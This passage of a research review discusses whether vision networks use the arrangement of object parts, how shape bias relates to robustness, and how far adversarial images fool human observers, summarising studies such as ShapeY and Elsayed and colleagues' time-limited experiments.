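The best networks came close to the human score, so it is no longer accurate to say that networks in general ignore how parts fit together. The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same design and ImageNet accuracy, but one is more than three times as good at using arrangement. All the scores in the table are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably has 72 pairs and a margin of error of about ten points, which is much smaller than the gap between those two networks.

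Doshi and colleagues also studied how DINOv2 solves the anagrams by restricting attention in one layer at a time, so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this cut the anagram score sharply. Blocking only the nearby patches made almost no difference. The network evidently compares distant regions, as it would have to if it were using the arrangement of parts.

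The patches are squares cut from a grid, so they seldom coincide with a head or a leg. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether a network is sensitive to the whole configuration, not whether it represents parts.

BagNet's score also matters for defences because PatchGuard uses BagNet. A classifier can have a guarantee against small patches and still be almost insensitive to how the parts of an image are arranged, so this kind of robustness does not depend on seeing shapes as people do.

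### Shape, texture and robustness

Many researchers have hoped that a network would become robust if it learned to rely on shape more than texture. The idea goes back to Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2018 used a program to paint the texture of one object onto the shape of another. People shown a bear with the texture of a clock would answer "bear", but networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture. When the team trained networks on images with randomised textures, both shape bias and resistance to corruptions such as noise and blur increased, as *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts.

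The usual measure of shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

People have a shape bias of 0.96, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). But a network can score high by naming a few shapes correctly and getting everything else wrong. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

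Kim and colleagues found that many of the images originally used to show texture bias are hard to read. When convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, they recognised the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues then made a cleaner set, with objects that have a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture, and the same networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Part of the texture bias may therefore come from images in which the shape was barely visible. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a 2025 paper, disputes the bias and notes that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

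Shape bias may be a side effect of adversarial robustness rather than its cause. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than ordinary networks do, and beat them on silhouettes and on images with altered textures. But the shape bias appeared as a result of training against attacks. The study also found that this training makes a network's filters smoother, which blocks noise in individual pixels. Smoother filters also blur fine texture, which could explain the preference for shape.

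Experiments that raise shape bias directly are less encouraging. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), training on edge maps made networks more shape-biased but not consistently more robust. Varying the style of the training images improved robustness more, and shape bias seemed to be a by-product of that variation. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias rose, networks usually coped better with changes of style but worse with noise.

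All of this evidence concerns corruptions that nobody optimised to cause an error. So does the most encouraging correlation in Doshi and colleagues' paper, where the anagram score predicts resistance to noise (r = 0.81) better than shape bias does (r = 0.62). The networks with the best anagram scores had also learned from very large image datasets, which may explain both their scores and their resistance to noise.

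Three methods of raising shape bias, including adversarial training, had little or no effect on the anagram score. Stronger adversarial training steadily increased shape bias but did not make networks better at using the arrangement of parts. Networks can therefore become more resistant to small perturbations without learning how an object's parts fit together.

### Good at shapes and still easy to fool

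*ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) tested how well 321 networks match objects by shape alone, using 68,200 images of 200 untextured grey objects rendered from many angles. For each image, the test used the network's features to find the most similar image in the collection, and counted the match as correct if it showed the same object. To make this harder, the test excluded views of the same object that were too close to the original. In the main comparison, a correct match had to differ from the original by at least 27° in pitch and 27° in rotation within the picture.

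| Network | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained for shape bias on altered textures | 27% |
| ResNet-50 | 53% |
| DINOv2 | 62% |

Training for shape bias halved the score. Nam and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a network to follow contours, which change when the object turns, while shape, as they define it, stays the same. The ordinary ResNet-50 struggled with changes of background. Even when its candidates included the same object from the same view, with the background changed from dark to light, it picked a different object nearly 60% of the time.

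A single layer trained on ResNet-50's features could identify 79% of the 200 grey objects, so the objects were not simply too unfamiliar for the network. The features contain the information needed to identify most of the objects, but they do not keep different views of one object closer together than views of different objects. Further training on half of the objects raised accuracy on the other half from 53% to as much as 70%, but the retrained networks failed almost every time the background changed.

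DINOv2 had the best score of all 321 networks and also did well on the anagrams, but its sensitivity to shape and arrangement did not by itself protect it from attack. Nam and colleagues could alter images so that DINOv2 represented one object as similar to a completely different one. They show examples but give no success rate. DINOv2 also had no adversarial training, and a network that combined such training with sensitivity to shape and arrangement might do better.

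### Adversarial images shown to people

Small perturbations affect people a little. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten networks at once, on the theory that a pattern that fools many different networks might also fool a brain. In front of each network they added a layer that blurs the edges of the picture, as the eye does. The perturbations could be as large as 32/255, four times the usual limit for tiny images, and were visible on the screen.

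Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to stop further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". In a control condition, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but spoiled its effect on networks.

People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, a moderate effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Similar attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time against two networks that had not been used to make the images.

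People might make more errors only because the perturbation hid something important. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people images of objects that matched neither answer, such as an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and asked "cat or dog?" People under a time limit chose the attacker's class more often than chance, but without the limit the perturbations generally didn't change what people saw.

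Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and shrank the perturbations to between 2/255 and 16/255. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, so the original object could not decide the answer. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people's choices matched the network's on average about 54–56% of the time (guessing would give 50%). At 2/255, the figure in the omelette experiment was 52%, while a network that had not been used to make the images made the choice the attack was designed to produce in 85.3% of trials.

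People pick up some of the same signal as networks, but it rarely changes what they call an object. They made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name single images altered by 16/255. The perturbations that swayed people most came from transformers and had more structure along the edges of the object. That fits a visual system that depends on edges, as in Biederman's theory, but it doesn't show that people assemble the edges into parts.

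### Guessing the machine's label

Some adversarial images are abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. An attacker can evolve such a pattern until a network classifies it with high confidence as a bagel or an armadillo. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to these patterns and to several other kinds of adversarial image. In their first experiment, 98% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance.

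Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure counts people and not answers. In the version with 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the machine on 2 images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it. By that method, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree too. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of matching answers:

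| Images | Choice | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch | machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
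| Solid objects with altered surfaces | machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network is above chance everywhere, but they may only be ruling out labels that obviously do not fit. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the abstract patterns. One was a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano with over 99% confidence. The alternative labels for it were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which could also contain such a curve. With similarly plausible alternatives for all ten patterns, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% for chance. They also made other images that fooled networks, and on these people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

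Most of these experiments asked people to predict a machine's labels, although they are often cited as evidence about whether people are fooled. They show that people and networks share some crude associations, such as orange curves with volcanoes, and that a network assigns one label where a person sees several possibilities.

The photographs with a patch are the most useful case for a defence. The patch sat in a corner, away from the main object, and people could often tell what it was meant to resemble. They would probably see a daisy with something else beside it. If so, people resist the patch by treating it as a separate object, much as a CompositionalNet treats it as an occluder, and they don't need to divide the daisy into parts to do that.

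### Nobody has had full access to a brain

The comparison between people and networks is also uneven, because attacks that reduce a network's accuracy to zero are usually white-box, whereas the attacks on people all came from substitute models. Networks also look more robust when the substitute is a poor match for them, as ROCK did. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might still be very vulnerable to attacks that today's networks cannot produce.

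Using a network that more closely matches the primate visual system seems to help predict how people respond to altered images. Veerabadran and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which a team trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter images. People and monkeys both responded as the network predicted. The alterations were easy to see, so they were not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. Ford and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, when images have very many pixels, any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images must have adversarial examples close by. People make such mistakes, and networks now outperform them on some corruptions.

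People still have an advantage over networks. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the same kind of borrowed attack moved a network's choices 35 points from chance and people's only 2. But the evidence that people resist these attacks comes only from attacks designed on something other than a person.

### Explanations that do not need parts

If recognising objects by their parts protects people, it should be harder to make them mistake a spider for a snake, which has quite different parts, than a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues' results provide a rough test. The real perturbation caused more errors than the upside-down one for 16 of 24 people with spiders and snakes (67%), 22 of 35 with cats and dogs (63%), and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage (72%). These results show no sign of extra protection for spiders and snakes, though the groups are small and the experiment was not designed to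 test this.

Several other differences between people and networks could explain the resistance.

The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas standard classifiers pass information in one direction. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that feedback helps people resist adversarial images, because people did better with more time. But people already resisted most of the effect at 63 milliseconds, and feedback can explain only the improvement that came with extra time. Veerabadran and colleagues cite networks with feedback or sideways connections that withstand attacks better. Such results need careful testing, since repeated processing can also hide the gradient, as routing did in capsule networks.

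The human eye has high resolution only near the centre of gaze, so fine changes elsewhere in the picture never reach the brain. The eye also keeps moving and sampling the scene again, while a network receives one fixed grid of pixels. Crudely copying these features has not worked well so far. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which uses noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, lost most of its apparent robustness under an adaptive attack.

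**Experience.** People learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes, and they use vision to walk, to reach for objects and to avoid them, as well as to name them. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks become more robust when they train on larger datasets and when they learn several tasks at once. Nobody has shown that learning from multiple views, as VGGT does, helps against perturbations.

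Networks that separate an object from its background, or estimate depth, also tend to be more robust, according to the same literature review. This explanation is the closest to Biederman's because it involves the structure of the scene, but it doesn't require dividing an object into parts. On PartImageNet, neither object outlines nor part outlines improved accuracy under attack.

People may also resist perturbations before they have found any parts. Biederman's theory assumes that edges have already been extracted. If human edge extraction ignores most of what an attacker adds, people would be robust whether they then recognised geons, stored views or whole outlines. In that case, a network that learned to find parts with the same kind of filters as an ordinary classifier would copy the later steps of human recognition but lack the step that makes people robust.
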